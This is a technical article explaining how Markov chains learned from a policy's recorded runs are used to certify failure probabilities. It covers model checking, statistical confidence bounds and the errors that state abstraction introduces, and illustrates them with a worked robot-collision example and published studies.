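# What finite-state models built from a policy's observed trajectories can and cannot certify

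## From recorded runs to a failure probability

A learned Markov chain is a small statistical model of how a trained decision-making system behaves. To build one, an assessor runs the system many times, sorts the situations it passes through into a finite list of states, and estimates from the records how often one state follows another. A model checker, a program that computes probabilities on such models, then calculates how likely the chain is to reach a state classed as unsafe. In *ProbGuard*, Wang and Wei (2025) build such chains for a self-driving system and for a household agent that runs on a language model.

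The method's main appeal is that it needs only recorded behaviour, not access to the inside of the neural network. But the resulting probability then depends on the recorded runs and the chosen states, and readers can overlook both when the probability looks precise. Its value as evidence about the real system depends on every step of the procedure, beginning with the justification for modelling the system as a chain.

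### Why a fixed policy gives a chain

A policy is a rule that chooses actions, such as a neural network that turns camera images into steering commands or a language-model agent that picks the next tool to use. A rollout is one recorded run of the policy from a start state to an end. Rollouts are on-policy if the policy under assessment chose the actions in them. This matters because a policy shapes the distribution of states it encounters, as *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) points out. A cautious robot rarely comes close to a wall, so a reckless robot's rollouts would give a poor estimate of how often the cautious one does.

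The standard description of the environment is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for every state s and action a, the probability P(s, a, s′) that the next state is s′. Only the choice of action remains open, and a fixed policy closes it. If the policy picks action a in state s with probability π(a | s), then the probability of moving from s to s′ is

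p(s → s′) = Σ π(a | s) · P(s, a, s′), summed over all actions a.

With the actions removed, the model is a Markov chain, a finite set of states that each have a list of transition probabilities adding up to 1. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (Gross et al., 2026) describes this step as collapsing the decision process into a chain whose behaviour is fully determined by the transition probabilities and the policy.

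*Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) gives an example with four states, A to D. In state A, the policy chooses "up" with probability 0.3 and "down" with probability 0.7. "Up" leads to B with probability 0.2 and to C with probability 0.8, while "down" leads to C with probability 0.4 and to D with probability 0.6. The resulting Markov chain moves from A to B with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, to C with probability 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.52, and to D with probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42.

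The argument requires that the environment's next state depend only on the present state and action, and that the policy's choice of action depend only on the present state. Together these conditions give the Markov property, meaning that the next state depends only on the present state and not on how the run reached it. An agent that uses its own history breaks the second condition. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) mentions the usual remedy of including the relevant history in the state, which increases the number of states and transitions.

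A fixed policy must also have a fixed way of choosing actions. Gross and Spieker tested this on a simplified version of the video game *Crazy Climber*. The probability of a collision was 0 when the policy always took its most probable action and 1 when it sampled from its actual action probabilities. A language-model agent therefore counts as a different policy if an operator runs it at a different sampling temperature from the one an assessor used to record it.

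So far, a state has been a complete description of a situation. For a robot, that includes position, speed, every sensor reading and much else, which gives far too many states to count the transitions between them. The assessor therefore groups these concrete states into abstract states, and the model treats each group as a single state. Wang and Wei define their abstract states by yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen, so n conditions give at most 2ⁿ abstract states. The abstract states may lack the Markov property even when the concrete states have it.

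### Counting the robot's moves

Suppose a robot drives through a cluttered room, and an assessor records 1,000 complete runs. The model has four abstract states: "clear", "near an obstacle" ("near" for short), "finished" and "collision". Every run starts in "clear" and stops in one of the last two. The assessor notes a transition each time the abstract state changes, and estimates each transition probability by its frequency:

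estimate of p(i → j) = (number of moves from i to j) / (number of visits to i).

| From | To | Count | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| clear | near | 300 of 1,270 | 0.2362 |
| clear | finished | 970 of 1,270 | 0.7638 |
| near | clear | 270 of 300 | 0.9000 |
| near | finished | 28 of 300 | 0.0933 |
| near | collision | 2 of 300 | 0.0067 |

The counts are consistent. "Clear" has 1,270 visits because 1,000 runs start there and 270 moves lead back to it, and the three ways of stopping account for all 1,000 runs (970 + 28 + 2). Real applications use the same arithmetic. In Wang and Wei's household model, the agent went from "in the kitchen, stove off" to "stove on" in 31 of 184 cases, so the estimated probability of that transition is 16.85%.

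Each frequency estimates the whole sum in the formula for p(s → s′), so it combines the robot's choices with chance events in the room. The two can't be separated using the counts alone. The table therefore applies only to that policy in that environment, and the assessor needs new runs if the robot is retrained.

The modeller also chooses when to record a transition. Wang and Wei log the driving system's abstract state at every control cycle, ten times a second, so a car waiting at a red light produces many transitions from a state to itself. Leaving out these repeats, as in the robot's table, doesn't affect the probability of ever reaching a collision, but it changes the meaning of "within ten steps", which is ten changes of state for the robot and one second for the car.

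### Solving for the failure probability

The failure probability is the probability that a run reaches an unsafe state, here "collision". Write x(s) for its value when the run is in state s. Each x(s) is the average of the values of the states that can come next, weighted by the transition probabilities:

```
x(clear)     = (300/1270) · x(near) + (970/1270) · x(finished)
x(near)      = (270/300) · x(clear) + (28/300) · x(finished) + (2/300) · x(collision)
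x(finished)  = 0
x(collision) = 1
```

Katoen (2018), in *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems*, states the general rule that the probabilities of reaching a set of states are the unique solution of a system of linear equations. The solution is unique only because of the third line. Without it, averaging would yield only x(finished) = x(finished), since a finished run stays finished, and any number satisfies that equation. The solver must therefore first find the states from which no path leads to a collision and set their values to 0.

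Substituting the second equation into the first gives x(clear) = (270/1270) · x(clear) + 2/1270, so (1000/1270) · x(clear) = 2/1270 and x(clear) = 0.002. This equals the share of the 1,000 runs that ended in a collision, which is no coincidence. The value from "near" is higher, about 0.0085. Wang and Wei use such state-by-state values for monitoring. Their system recomputes the probability of staying safe as the agent acts and intervenes when it drops below a threshold.

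Adding up the probabilities of all the paths that end in a collision gives the same answer. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) gives the probability of a finite path as the product of its transition probabilities. The path from "clear" to "near" and straight into a collision has probability 300/1270 × 2/300, or about 0.00157. The path on which the robot returns to "clear" after the first obstacle and collides on its second approach adds about 0.00033. Longer paths add smaller and smaller amounts, and the total is 0.002.

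Nobody solves large systems by hand. PRISM and Storm are two widely used model checkers, and both read models in the PRISM language, in which the robot takes a few lines:

```
dtmc
module robot
  s : [0..3] init 0;   // 0 clear, 1 near, 2 finished, 3 collision
  [] s=0 -> 300/1270 : (s'=1) + 970/1270 : (s'=2);
  [] s=1 -> 270/300 : (s'=0) + 28/300 : (s'=2) + 2/300 : (s'=3);
  [] s=2 -> 1 : (s'=2);
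  [] s=3 -> 1 : (s'=3);
endmodule
label "collision" = s=3;
```

The first line declares a discrete-time Markov chain. Each line with an arrow lists the moves out of one state with their probabilities. The safety query is then

`P=? [ F "collision" ]`

where F stands for "eventually", and the answer is 0.002. PRISM's *The P operator*, a page of the tool's manual, lists the variants. `P<0.01 [ F "collision" ]` asks whether the probability is below one per cent and returns true. `P=? [ F<=2 "collision" ]` allows only two transitions and returns 0.00157, the risk of crashing at the first obstacle.

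*Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) uses the same notation and shows a precision setting that newcomers can misread. Storm solves its equations to a precision of 10⁻⁶ by default. For a board game in the tutorial, the best achievable probability of winning is 0.6314, but Storm returns 0.5815 when the precision is loosened to 0.1. This precision applies only to the arithmetic, and it stays the same whether the counts behind a model come from a thousand runs or a million.

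### Learned chains and computed chains

The robot's chain is learned, meaning that its transition probabilities are estimated from rollouts. Much of the literature on "verified" policies instead covers chains computed from environment probabilities P(s, a, s′) that are already specified. A program looks up the policy's action in each state and uses P to calculate the chain's transition probabilities, without rollouts or sampling error.

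Gross and Spieker did this in 2024 with a program that starts from the initial state, follows every action to which the policy gives a positive probability, adds the states that can result, and passes the finished chain to the model checker Storm. On a simplified version of the game *Freeway*, in which a chicken crosses a busy road, the trained policy got the chicken across with probability 0.7. Checking the environment without the policy gave 1.0, an upper bound on what any policy could achieve. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) applies the approach to language models used as policies, and *COOL-MC* (2026) applies it to a neural policy that manages a stock of blood platelets.

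Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026), in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, address environments with too many states to list. They, too, group states by conditions, but they build the groups so that the abstract model can only overstate the danger, and they split a group whenever it produces a false alarm. For one small network that stacks four blocks, where failure means too many blocks on the table, their program took 18 seconds to bound the probability of failure between 0.37 and 0.41. The interval needs no confidence level because, given the environment model, it is guaranteed to contain the true value. The obstacle is computing time, as the program finished 16 of its 32 test cases within twelve hours and four gigabytes of memory. General-purpose model checkers failed on almost all of the 32.

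A computed chain avoids most of the questions about evidence. Its transition probabilities don't need intervals around them, and it includes transitions that never appeared in a recording, even those leading to a failure that happens once in a billion runs. The result still depends on whether the environment model is right, and the probabilities treated as "given" are sometimes estimates from an earlier stage.

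The sepsis study by Gross, for example, computes a survival probability of 0.8751 for a neural treatment policy, which is exact for a model with 717 states. Earlier researchers had built that model from about 17,000 patient records by grouping the patients' conditions into clusters and estimating the transition probabilities from treatment between 2001 and 2012. Gross lists both the clustering and the estimation from past treatment as limitations and adds that the benchmark should not guide medical practice. The 0.8751 has no sampling error as a property of the model, but as an estimate of patients' survival it is subject to every difficulty of a learned chain.

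When a simulator exposes its transition probabilities, an assessor can compute the chain from them. A simulator that only produces runs makes data easy to collect, but a chain built from those runs is still learned.

### The parts of a certificate

The robot's 0.002 is an estimate, whereas a certificate is a bound on the failure probability, stated with its confidence level and assumptions. Readers need all three to understand the claim.

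The first step is to define the property by specifying where runs start, which states are unsafe, and whether there is a time limit. The choice of start states is easy to overlook and can change the failure probability considerably. Vinzent and colleagues call a policy unsafe if even one permitted start state leads to failure with more than the allowed probability. Gross instead averages over starts by adding an initial state that leads to the clinical states in the proportions in which patients were admitted. When a model has several initial states, PRISM reports the range of values across them. For the robot, all runs start in "clear", the unsafe state is "collision", and there is no time limit.

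The bound is either a number that the failure probability should not exceed or an estimate with a margin of error ε on either side. The confidence level, 1 − δ, means that if a team repeated the whole exercise many times with fresh runs, at least a fraction 1 − δ of the resulting bounds would be true. It is not the probability that this particular robot is safe. Wang and Wei define a learned chain as accurate for a given property if the learned and true probabilities differ by at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sampling.

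That definition already makes an assumption about states, namely that there is an unknown true chain to compare with the learned one. Assumptions about sampling cover how the assessor chose the runs, whether they were independent, and whether all of them were counted. Wang and Wei draw the inputs for their runs uniformly by default, but allow other choices if the real distribution is known. Uniform inputs give the failure probability when every input is equally common, which may be far from the conditions the agent will work in. The last group of assumptions is that the policy and its surroundings stay the same in deployment as they were during the runs.

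A complete certificate for the robot would read roughly like this: with confidence 1 − δ, the probability that a run from "clear" ever reaches "collision" is at most b. It would also state the assumptions behind that bound, which are that the four states form a Markov chain, that the 1,000 runs were independent and typical of later use, and that neither the robot nor the room changes. So far, the counts have given an estimate of 0.002 for this probability but no values for b or δ, and none of the counts in the table tests the assumptions.

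## Deciding whether to build a model or count failures

The robot's certificate still needs a bound b and a confidence level. The quickest way to get both is to ignore the four states and treat each of the 1,000 runs as one trial that either ended in a collision or did not. This is called statistical model checking. An assessor samples complete runs, counts those with the property of interest, and puts a confidence interval around their share. The method needs no transition probabilities and almost no memory. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) contrasts it with learning a model, which takes memory that grows with the square of the number of states. Because counting is simpler, anyone who builds a chain should know what it adds to the count.

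### Two collisions in a thousand runs

Suppose the n runs are independent and each fails with the same unknown probability p. Okamoto proved in 1959 that the observed share of failures then exceeds p by ε or more with probability at most e^(−2nε²). The same limit holds for an error in the other direction. Allowing δ/2 for each direction gives the number of runs that guarantees a margin of ε:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

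Many authors call this the Hoeffding bound, after a later and more general inequality. For 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) and a margin of ε = 0.01, it requires 18,445 runs. Because ε is squared, a margin of 0.001 requires a hundred times as many runs, about 1.84 million. For the robot's 1,000 runs, the margin is 0.043, so the bound shows only that the failure probability is below about 0.045, more than twenty times the estimate.

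The bound is so loose because it uses the same margin for every p, although a share near zero fluctuates much less than a share near one half. The exact binomial interval, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, takes the observed share into account. Its upper limit is the value of p at which two or fewer collisions in 1,000 runs would have a probability of only 2.5%:

(1 − p)^1000 + 1000 · p · (1 − p)^999 + 499,500 · p² · (1 − p)^998 = 0.025

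The solution is about 0.0072. The lower limit is about 0.0002, the value at which two or more collisions would have a probability of 2.5%. Two collisions in 1,000 runs therefore give a 95% interval from 0.0002 to 0.0072. A certificate requires only an upper limit, so the assessor can put the whole 5% error probability on that side, which lowers b to 0.0063.

Even in the worst case, with p near one half, the exact interval reaches a margin of 0.01 after 9,701 runs, whereas Okamoto's bound needs 18,445. Budde and colleagues recommend the exact interval and advise against using Okamoto's bound to estimate probabilities. In *What Are the Odds?*, Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) compared the exact interval with the main alternatives and found it narrowest when the probability is close to 0 or 1, as failure probabilities usually are.

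Software often uses a different method by default. The textbook interval, based on the normal distribution, has an upper limit of 0.0048 for the robot. That is too low, since a robot that collided in 0.5% of its runs would produce two or fewer collisions in 1,000 runs about one time in eight. Budde and colleagues call a method sound if its intervals contain the true value at least as often as the stated confidence level. Of the eleven tools they surveyed, five of the eight that accept a fixed number of runs used a sound method by default, but only two of the ten that accept a target margin did. PRISM's default method was unsound in both settings.

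Given a target margin, many tools check the interval after every run and stop once it is narrow enough. The width depends on the failures seen so far, so the stopping point depends on the data and the stated confidence level no longer holds. An assessor can avoid this by fixing the number of runs in advance, or by allocating part of δ to a pilot sample and using the result to calculate how many further runs to collect.

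### Why the chain gives the same answer

The chain's failure probability for the robot was 0.002, exactly the share of runs that ended in a collision. The two always agree when all runs start in the same state, the assessor records each run until it reaches a final state, and the transition estimates are plain frequencies. Grünewälder and Obermayer (2009), in *The Optimal Unbiased Value Estimator*, credit Singh and Sutton with a 1996 theorem that covers this case. For failure probabilities, there is a short proof by counting transitions.

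Let n be the number of runs and k the number that fail. Write n(i → j) for the number of moves from state i to state j, and n(i) for the number of visits to i. A run that enters a non-final state must also leave it, so entries equal exits at every such state. The start state has n extra entries, one for the beginning of each run. For every non-final state j, therefore,

n(j) = Σ n(i → j), summed over all i, plus n if j is the start state.

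The chain's failure probabilities x satisfy x(i) = Σ [n(i → j)/n(i)] · x(j). Multiplying by n(i) removes the fractions:

n(i) · x(i) = Σ n(i → j) · x(j), summed over all j.

Now add up these equations for all non-final states i. The left side is the sum of n(i) · x(i). On the right, the failure state contributes k, because runs enter it k times and its x is 1, while safe final states contribute 0. Each non-final state j contributes x(j) times the number of moves into it. By the balance of entries and exits, that number is n(j), or n(j) − n for the start state. The right side is thus the same sum as the left, minus n · x(start), plus k. The sums cancel and leave

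x(start) = k/n.

The robot's entries and exits balance at both "clear" and "near". With the fractions removed, its two equations are

```
1270 · x(clear) = 300 · x(near)
 300 · x(near)  = 270 · x(clear) + 2
```

Adding them and cancelling 300 · x(near) gives 1,000 · x(clear) = 2.

The proof does not require the next state to be independent of the past. The frequencies can average over runs with very different histories, and the total is still correct. The choice of states doesn't matter either, as long as failures and safe endings remain separate final states. If the assessor merged "clear" and "near" into a single "driving" state, the robot would leave that state 1,000 times, two of those exits would be collisions, and the answer would again be 0.002.

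For this query, the chain provides no evidence beyond the count, and abstraction does no harm. We can also drop the assumption that the four states form a Markov chain from the certificate. If the remaining assumptions about the runs, the robot and the room hold, then with 95% confidence, the probability that a run from "clear" ends in a collision is at most 0.0063.

The conditions are easy to break. Some assessors smooth their estimates by adding a small number to every count, so that rare transitions don't get a probability of zero. Adding 1 to each of the robot's five counts raises the chain's failure probability from 0.002 to about 0.0030, even with no new runs.

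Grünewälder and Obermayer prove that, even if the chain has the Markov property, no unbiased estimator (one that is right on average) computed from the same runs has a smaller expected error than the count. A standard way to improve an estimator is to average it over all the data sets with the same transition counts. Rearranging the robot's moves into different runs always gives 1,000 runs and two collisions, so averaging doesn't change the estimate. A biased estimator can still do better, for instance if it uses correct prior knowledge about the robot, but then the improvement comes from that knowledge.

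Estimating each transition separately can even make the result less precise, because an assessor who wants a guarantee has to put an interval around each estimate. Meggendorfer and colleagues propose skipping the inside of a region of states and directly estimating where runs leave it. On their benchmarks, doing this only for single intermediate states reduced the number of samples needed by a factor of 1.23 on average and 2.01 at best. The whole interior of the robot's chain is such a region, with one entrance and two exits. Estimating its exits directly means counting collisions.

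### Questions that pooling can help to answer

A chain is useful when a direct count can use only some of the data. Wang and Wei's monitor, for example, needs the failure probability from the agent's current state. For a robot in "near", the direct estimate is the fraction of runs reaching "near" that later collided. The chain also uses what other runs did in the states that can follow "near".

Cheikhi and Russo (2023), in *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*, work out how much this pooling helps. Temporal difference learning is a standard way of estimating long-term outcomes in reinforcement learning, and the version they analyse solves the same equations as a learned chain. Assuming the Markov property, they prove that, as the number of runs grows,

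(mean squared error of the chain) / (mean squared error of the direct count) → C(s),

where s is the state in question. To find C(s), take each state that can follow s and ask what fraction of all visits to it came from runs that had already passed through s. C(s) is a weighted average of these fractions, with the most weight on states that runs from s visit often and where the outcome is most uncertain. If every run starts in s, each fraction is 1 and pooling gains nothing.

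Their main example is a web shop that tests 100 versions of a page. Few visitors click through to the checkout, and few of those buy. A direct estimate for one version uses only the visitors who saw it. The chain pools the customers of all 100 versions to estimate the chance of a sale at the checkout, then multiplies it by the version's own click rate. In a simulation with 2,000 runs through about 120 layers of five states each, pooling cut the mean squared error for a start state by a factor of about 5. For the difference between two start states, the factor was up to 100. When runs from different start states didn't meet until the end, the two methods gave identical estimates.

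For the robot in "near", the estimated transition probabilities give C = 0.9986, so pooling would reduce the mean squared error by only about 0.14%. Nearly all the uncertainty is about what happens in "near", and every visit to "near" already belongs to a run that the direct count uses. The chain's value of 0.0085 therefore comes from the same two collisions as the direct count.

Cheikhi and Russo also explain that if the page a customer saw affects the chance of a sale at the checkout, the Markov property fails and the pooled estimate is biased. Recording the page in the checkout state would remove the bias, but it would also separate the customers again and lose the gain from pooling. Even when the Markov property holds, estimates from a chain with loops are usually somewhat biased for states in the middle of a run, although Grünewälder and Obermayer show that this bias shrinks exponentially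 as the number of runs grows.

New start states raise the same issue. All the recorded runs began in "clear", but an operator may want to set the robot down beside an obstacle. The chain again gives 0.0085, assuming a robot placed there behaves like one that drove there. It may not if, for instance, its controller relies on camera images from the approach.

Incomplete recordings are another case. Suppose the assessor had stopped every run after two changes of state. In the chain, about 0.16% of runs would have collided by then, and 21% would be back in "clear" with their outcome unknown. If the assessor makes no assumption about those runs, the failure probability could be anywhere from 0.0016 to 0.214, even before allowing for sampling error. Using the chain narrows this range to 0.002, but requires assuming that a robot back in "clear" faces the same risk as one that has just started.

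Medical statisticians have the same difficulty with patients who leave a study early. They usually use the Aalen–Johansen estimator, which estimates transitions separately at each point in time. According to *Non‐Markov Nonparametric Estimation of Complex Multistate Outcomes After Hematopoietic Stem Cell Transplantation*, it can still estimate the share of patients in each state at a given time without the Markov property, provided that patients drop out at random. Its estimates of transition probabilities are unreliable without that property. The robot's chain is more vulnerable because it uses one set of frequencies for all times. Early cut-offs overrepresent first obstacles in the data, which distorts the estimates if the robot handles later ones differently.

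A chain also lets us estimate how a change in conditions would affect the failure probability. If a more cluttered room doubled the probability of moving from "clear" to "near", from 0.236 to 0.472, the failure probability would rise from 0.002 to about 0.0055. It would more than double because a robot that gets past one obstacle would also be more likely to meet another. The count can't provide this estimate. But the calculation assumes that the robot handles each obstacle as before, and the recorded runs contain no evidence about its behaviour in the new room.

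### A sequence that no run contained

Suppose both recorded collisions happened at the first obstacle of their runs. Of the 300 visits to "near", 236 were first approaches and 64 were later ones. The assessor wants to know how likely the robot is to get past one obstacle and then collide with another. No run contains that sequence, so the direct estimate is 0.

The chain assigns the sequence a positive probability. The robot goes from "clear" to "near" and back with probability 300/1270 × 270/300, or 0.2126. Its failure probability from "clear" is again 0.002, so the sequence has probability 0.2126 × 0.002, or about 0.00043. The chain combines a return to "clear" from some runs with a collision from others.

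Whether that is right depends on whether earlier obstacles change how the robot handles later ones, which the counts don't show. One robot might treat every obstacle alike, while another might slow down for the rest of the run after its first obstacle and never collide after that. Both could have produced the table of counts, and the chain gives 0.00043 for both, but the true value for the second robot is zero. The chain's extra information comes entirely from the Markov property, which lets the assessor apply the collision rate of 2 in 300 to first and later approaches alike.

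The collision rates are 2 in 236 for first approaches and 0 in 64 for later ones, but this is too little data to tell the robots apart. A robot with a constant collision rate of 2 in 300 would get through 64 approaches without a collision about 65% of the time. To tell them apart, the assessor would need many more runs that continue past the first obstacle.

The example also shows that the total can be right when its parts are wrong. The chain gives a collision probability of 0.00157 at the first obstacle, where the observed share is 0.002. It gives another 0.00043 for later obstacles, which brings the total to 0.002. These errors don't cancel in a query about the first obstacle alone, or in one that limits the number of steps.

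### Learning and counting on the same systems

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Should We Learn Probabilistic Models for Model Checking?*, tested whether learning a model gives better answers than counting in the same amount of time. They used six systems from PRISM's benchmark collection, mostly communication and security protocols, along with randomly generated Markov chains. The true probabilities were known, and they measured each error as a fraction of the true value. They gave each method between 30 seconds and 30 minutes.

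The paper compared two learning programs with PRISM's statistical model checker. Both programs had to find the states as well as the transition probabilities. One, the existing program AALERGIA, arranges the recorded runs in a tree and merges points whose continuations look similar. The other, the paper's own program, uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines candidate models and keeps those that explain the runs well with few states.

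The genetic algorithm usually beat AALERGIA, but counting was "significantly more accurate" than either. Learning did well on small systems, such as random chains with eight states, but could be far off on larger ones. The equal time limit probably explains part of the gap, since counting can sample more runs while a learner is merging states. For plain failure queries on complete runs, the chain gives the same estimate as the count, so the time spent merging does not improve accuracy.

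Learned models can misestimate the probability that something happens within a limited number of steps. In one benchmark, a protocol in which computers elect a leader, the true probability of electing a leader within L rounds jumps as L increases. The counts followed the jumps, but the learned models gave a smooth curve, with large errors at three, four and five rounds. On a data-transfer protocol with very rare failures, the learned models gave a probability of 0 and counting was also ineffective, because the data contained no failures.

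Wang and colleagues found a stronger case for learning a model when an assessor can't restart the system and so has one long recording instead of many runs to count. They tested learning on simulated gene networks and on a water purification plant. For the largest networks, which had 1,024 states, they compared the learned long-run probability of each state with the true one. They considered the errors very small, but with 5,000 recorded steps the typical error was about 0.0004, or roughly 40% of the average state's probability of about 0.001.

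For the plant, they learned models of three of its roughly fifty sensors and tested them on 7,000 readings from another day. On average, the models gave the actual next reading a probability above 0.97 for two sensors and 0.99 for the third. But these readings change slowly, so a model that mostly predicts no change would also score well. The test did not measure how accurately the models predict a failure.

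## Choosing the states

The choice of abstract states doesn't affect the share of complete runs that end in a collision, but almost every other result computed from the chain relies on the Markov property, which grouping states together can destroy. For instance, the robot's "near" state covers every approach to an obstacle, whatever the speed.

### When grouped states form a chain

Suppose the concrete states form a Markov chain and the assessor sorts them into groups. The grouping is lumpable if, for any two groups A and B, all states in A have the same total probability of moving into B:

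Σ p(s → t) = Σ p(s′ → t), summed over all t in B, for all s and s′ in A.

It then makes no difference which state in A the system occupies or how it got there, so the groups themselves form a Markov chain. Verification researchers call nearly the same condition bisimulation. *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2023) defines it so that equivalent states must also carry the same labels, such as "safe" or "unsafe", and earn the same rewards.

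To see the condition fail, suppose the robot starts each run slowly and, once it has got past an obstacle, drives fast for the rest of the run. Suppose also that the assessor has recorded a million runs instead of 1,000 and that every count in the original table has grown exactly a thousandfold. The approaches then divide by speed as follows:

| Approach | Visits | Back to clear | Finished | Collision | Collision risk |
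|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| slow | 236,220 | 212,598 | 23,522 | 100 | 0.0004 |
| fast | 63,780 | 57,402 | 4,478 | 1,900 | 0.0298 |
| all | 300,000 | 270,000 | 28,000 | 2,000 | 0.0067 |

A fast approach is about 70 times as likely to end in a collision as a slow one, so "near" is not lumpable. If these frequencies are the true probabilities, we can compare the four-state chain's failure probability with the true one. A robot on a fast approach can collide at once, with probability 0.0298, or return to "clear" and make another fast approach, with probability 0.9 × 0.2362 = 0.2126. Its failure probability x therefore satisfies x = 0.0298 + 0.2126 · x, which gives x = 0.0378.

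| Failure probability | Four-state chain | True value |
|---|---|---|
| from the start | 0.0020 | 0.0020 |
| from "near", slow approach | 0.0085 | 0.0085 |
| from "near", fast approach | 0.0085 | 0.0378 |
| from "near", average over all visits | 0.0085 | 0.0147 |
| from the start, within two moves | 0.0016 | 0.0001 |
| from the start, within four moves | 0.0019 | 0.0016 |

A monitor that relied on the chain would understate the risk of a fast approach by a factor of 4.5. For a limit of two moves, the chain overstates the risk by a factor of about 16, because it applies the average collision rate to first approaches, which are all slow.

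Splitting "near" by speed fixes only part of this. "Clear" then violates the condition, because a robot at the start of a run next makes a slow approach, while a robot that has passed an obstacle next makes a fast one. The five-state chain gives 0.0316 for a fast approach, closer to 0.0378, but still gives 0.0016 for two moves. Both answers become correct only when the assessor also splits "clear" into before and after the first obstacle.

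### An error that more runs do not remove

Each transition probability in a grouped chain is an average over the concrete states in the group, weighted by how often the runs visit them. For the robot, the average is 0.787 × 0.0004 + 0.213 × 0.0298 = 0.0067. More runs make the estimate of this average more precise, but Aristoff, Webber and Zuckerman (2026) write out the average in *Markov state models revisited* and show that its effects persist even with infinite data.

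With a million runs, the exact 95% interval for the transition from "near" to "collision" is 0.0064 to 0.0070. The slow risk and the fast risk both lie outside it, and a hundred million runs would only make it ten times narrower around the same value. The interval is valid for the average over recorded approaches, but it doesn't cover the error of applying that average to a robot whose speed or history gives it a different risk.

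Aristoff and colleagues demonstrate the problem on a system small enough to solve exactly. A particle occupies one of eight positions in a row and at each step moves left, moves right or stays, with probability one third each (at either end, it stays with probability two thirds). They group the positions into four adjacent pairs and calculate the transition probabilities between pairs for free movement, in which the particle spends equal time in every position. They then use these probabilities to estimate how often the particle would reach the right-hand pair if it restarted on the left after every arrival. The grouped chain gives one arrival every 37 steps, but the true figure is one every 61. Particles travelling from left to right spend more time in the left half of each middle pair than freely moving ones do, so they are less likely to step into the next pair.

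The mismatch disappears if the runs used for counting start and end as the query specifies. Russo, Copperman and Zuckerman (2021), in *Unbiased estimation of equilibrium, rates, and committors from Markov state model analysis*, reach this conclusion for long-run quantities such as the average time to reach a target. The robot's runs meet this condition, so the chain gets the overall 0.002 right. It is harder to estimate the probability that a run already under way will reach one outcome before another. Aristoff and colleagues need two transition matrices for this, estimated from differently weighted data.

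Intervals around transition probabilities can also leave out most of the uncertainty. Kozlowski and Grubmüller (2023), in *Uncertainties in Markov State Models of Small Proteins*, built 104,789 models of four proteins, varying the recordings, the number of states and other settings. They compared the models' estimates of how long a protein's slowest shape changes take. Uncertainty from the limited number of counted transitions, often the only kind researchers report, was one of the smallest contributions. Repeating the clustering with a different random seed changed the estimates by a similar amount or more. The largest source was usually limited sampling, including protein shapes that the recordings had missed. These results concern timescales rather than failure probabilities, but in both cases the intervals leave out uncertainty from the choice of states.

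### Ways to form the states

The simplest method is to have an expert write yes-or-no conditions, or predicates, as Wang and Wei did for their household agent. The expert must know which facts affect the risk, and the method fails when a condition such as speed is missing. *Automatically 'Verifying' Discrete-Time Complex Systems through Learning, Abstraction and Refinement* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2016) tested the extreme case, in which the only predicate was the property being checked. On three benchmark systems and a simulated water plant, the learned models gave a probability of 1 every time, although the true values ranged from 0.09 to 0.64. In the paper's running example, this happens because the state "not failed" leads to failure with probability 0.002 and back to itself with probability 0.998, so the chain is certain to fail eventually. The robot's chain would do the same if the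 assessor merged "finished" with "clear".

Clustering defines states by a measure of similarity between observations instead of by the expert's conditions. It is standard in protein simulations, where a learned chain is usually called a *Markov state model*. *Markov-Type State Models to Describe Non-Markovian Dynamics* lists the usual steps: choose the features to measure, compress them to a few dimensions, cluster the compressed observations, combine clusters into larger long-lived states, and estimate the transitions. But observations that look alike can have different futures, as when two nearly identical camera images of the same obstacle are taken at different speeds.

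The number of clusters is a compromise. In *LiveCoMS Roundtable* (Zuckerman, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a collection of expert opinions, Giangreco and Caflisch note that small clusters leave few transitions to count, while large ones lose the local dynamics. Bowman's group uses thousands to tens of thousands of states for quantitative predictions, which requires large data sets to estimate the transitions. Voelz warns that methods designed to find the slowest motions often pick out irrelevant ones, such as one that appears in a single stray run.

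Protein researchers also lengthen the time between recorded states, so that the next recorded state depends less on where in its cluster the system was. Longer intervals can be dangerous for a safety query, because the counts omit any unsafe state that the system enters and leaves between two recordings. An assessor can avoid this by ending each run at its first unsafe state, however long the interval between recordings.

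### Merging similar histories

Another approach starts from complete histories and merges those with similar futures. AALERGIA, the program that Wang and colleagues compared with direct counting, does this in four steps:

1. It arranges the runs in a tree. Each node is a history, labelled with the number L of runs that begin with it.
2. Starting near the root, it compares pairs of nodes whose histories end in the same abstract state.
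3. For every possible continuation, it estimates the probability from each node. The nodes are compatible if these probabilities never differ by as much as √(6ε · ln L₁ / L₁) + √(6ε · ln L₂ / L₂), where ε is a setting that controls how readily nodes merge.
4. It merges compatible nodes, adding up their counts and those of their descendants. When no more nodes can merge, it divides the counts to get transition probabilities.

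The paper on learning, abstraction and refinement gives an example with 100 runs, in which 0 means "not failed" and 1 means "failed". After the history 00, 10 of 100 runs fail at the next step, and after 000, 2 of 90 do, so the failure rates differ by 0.078. AALERGIA's test for merging two histories checks whether such differences are within a limit that grows with ε. The proof that AALERGIA converges to the true model requires ε to be greater than 1, and even at ε = 1 the limit here is 0.526 + 0.548 = 1.07. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so histories with so few runs always pass the test. Merging these two gives both a failure probability of 12/190, or 0.063.

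The test is even less sensitive to differences in rare failures. For the robot that speeds up, AALERGIA would first compare "clear" at the start of a run with "clear" after one obstacle. The probability of a collision at the next obstacle is 0.0001 in one case and 0.0070 in the other. With 1,000 runs, the limit on the difference is about 0.59, so AALERGIA merges the nodes, combining slow approaches with fast ones. The limit would fall below the actual difference only after about 20 million runs.

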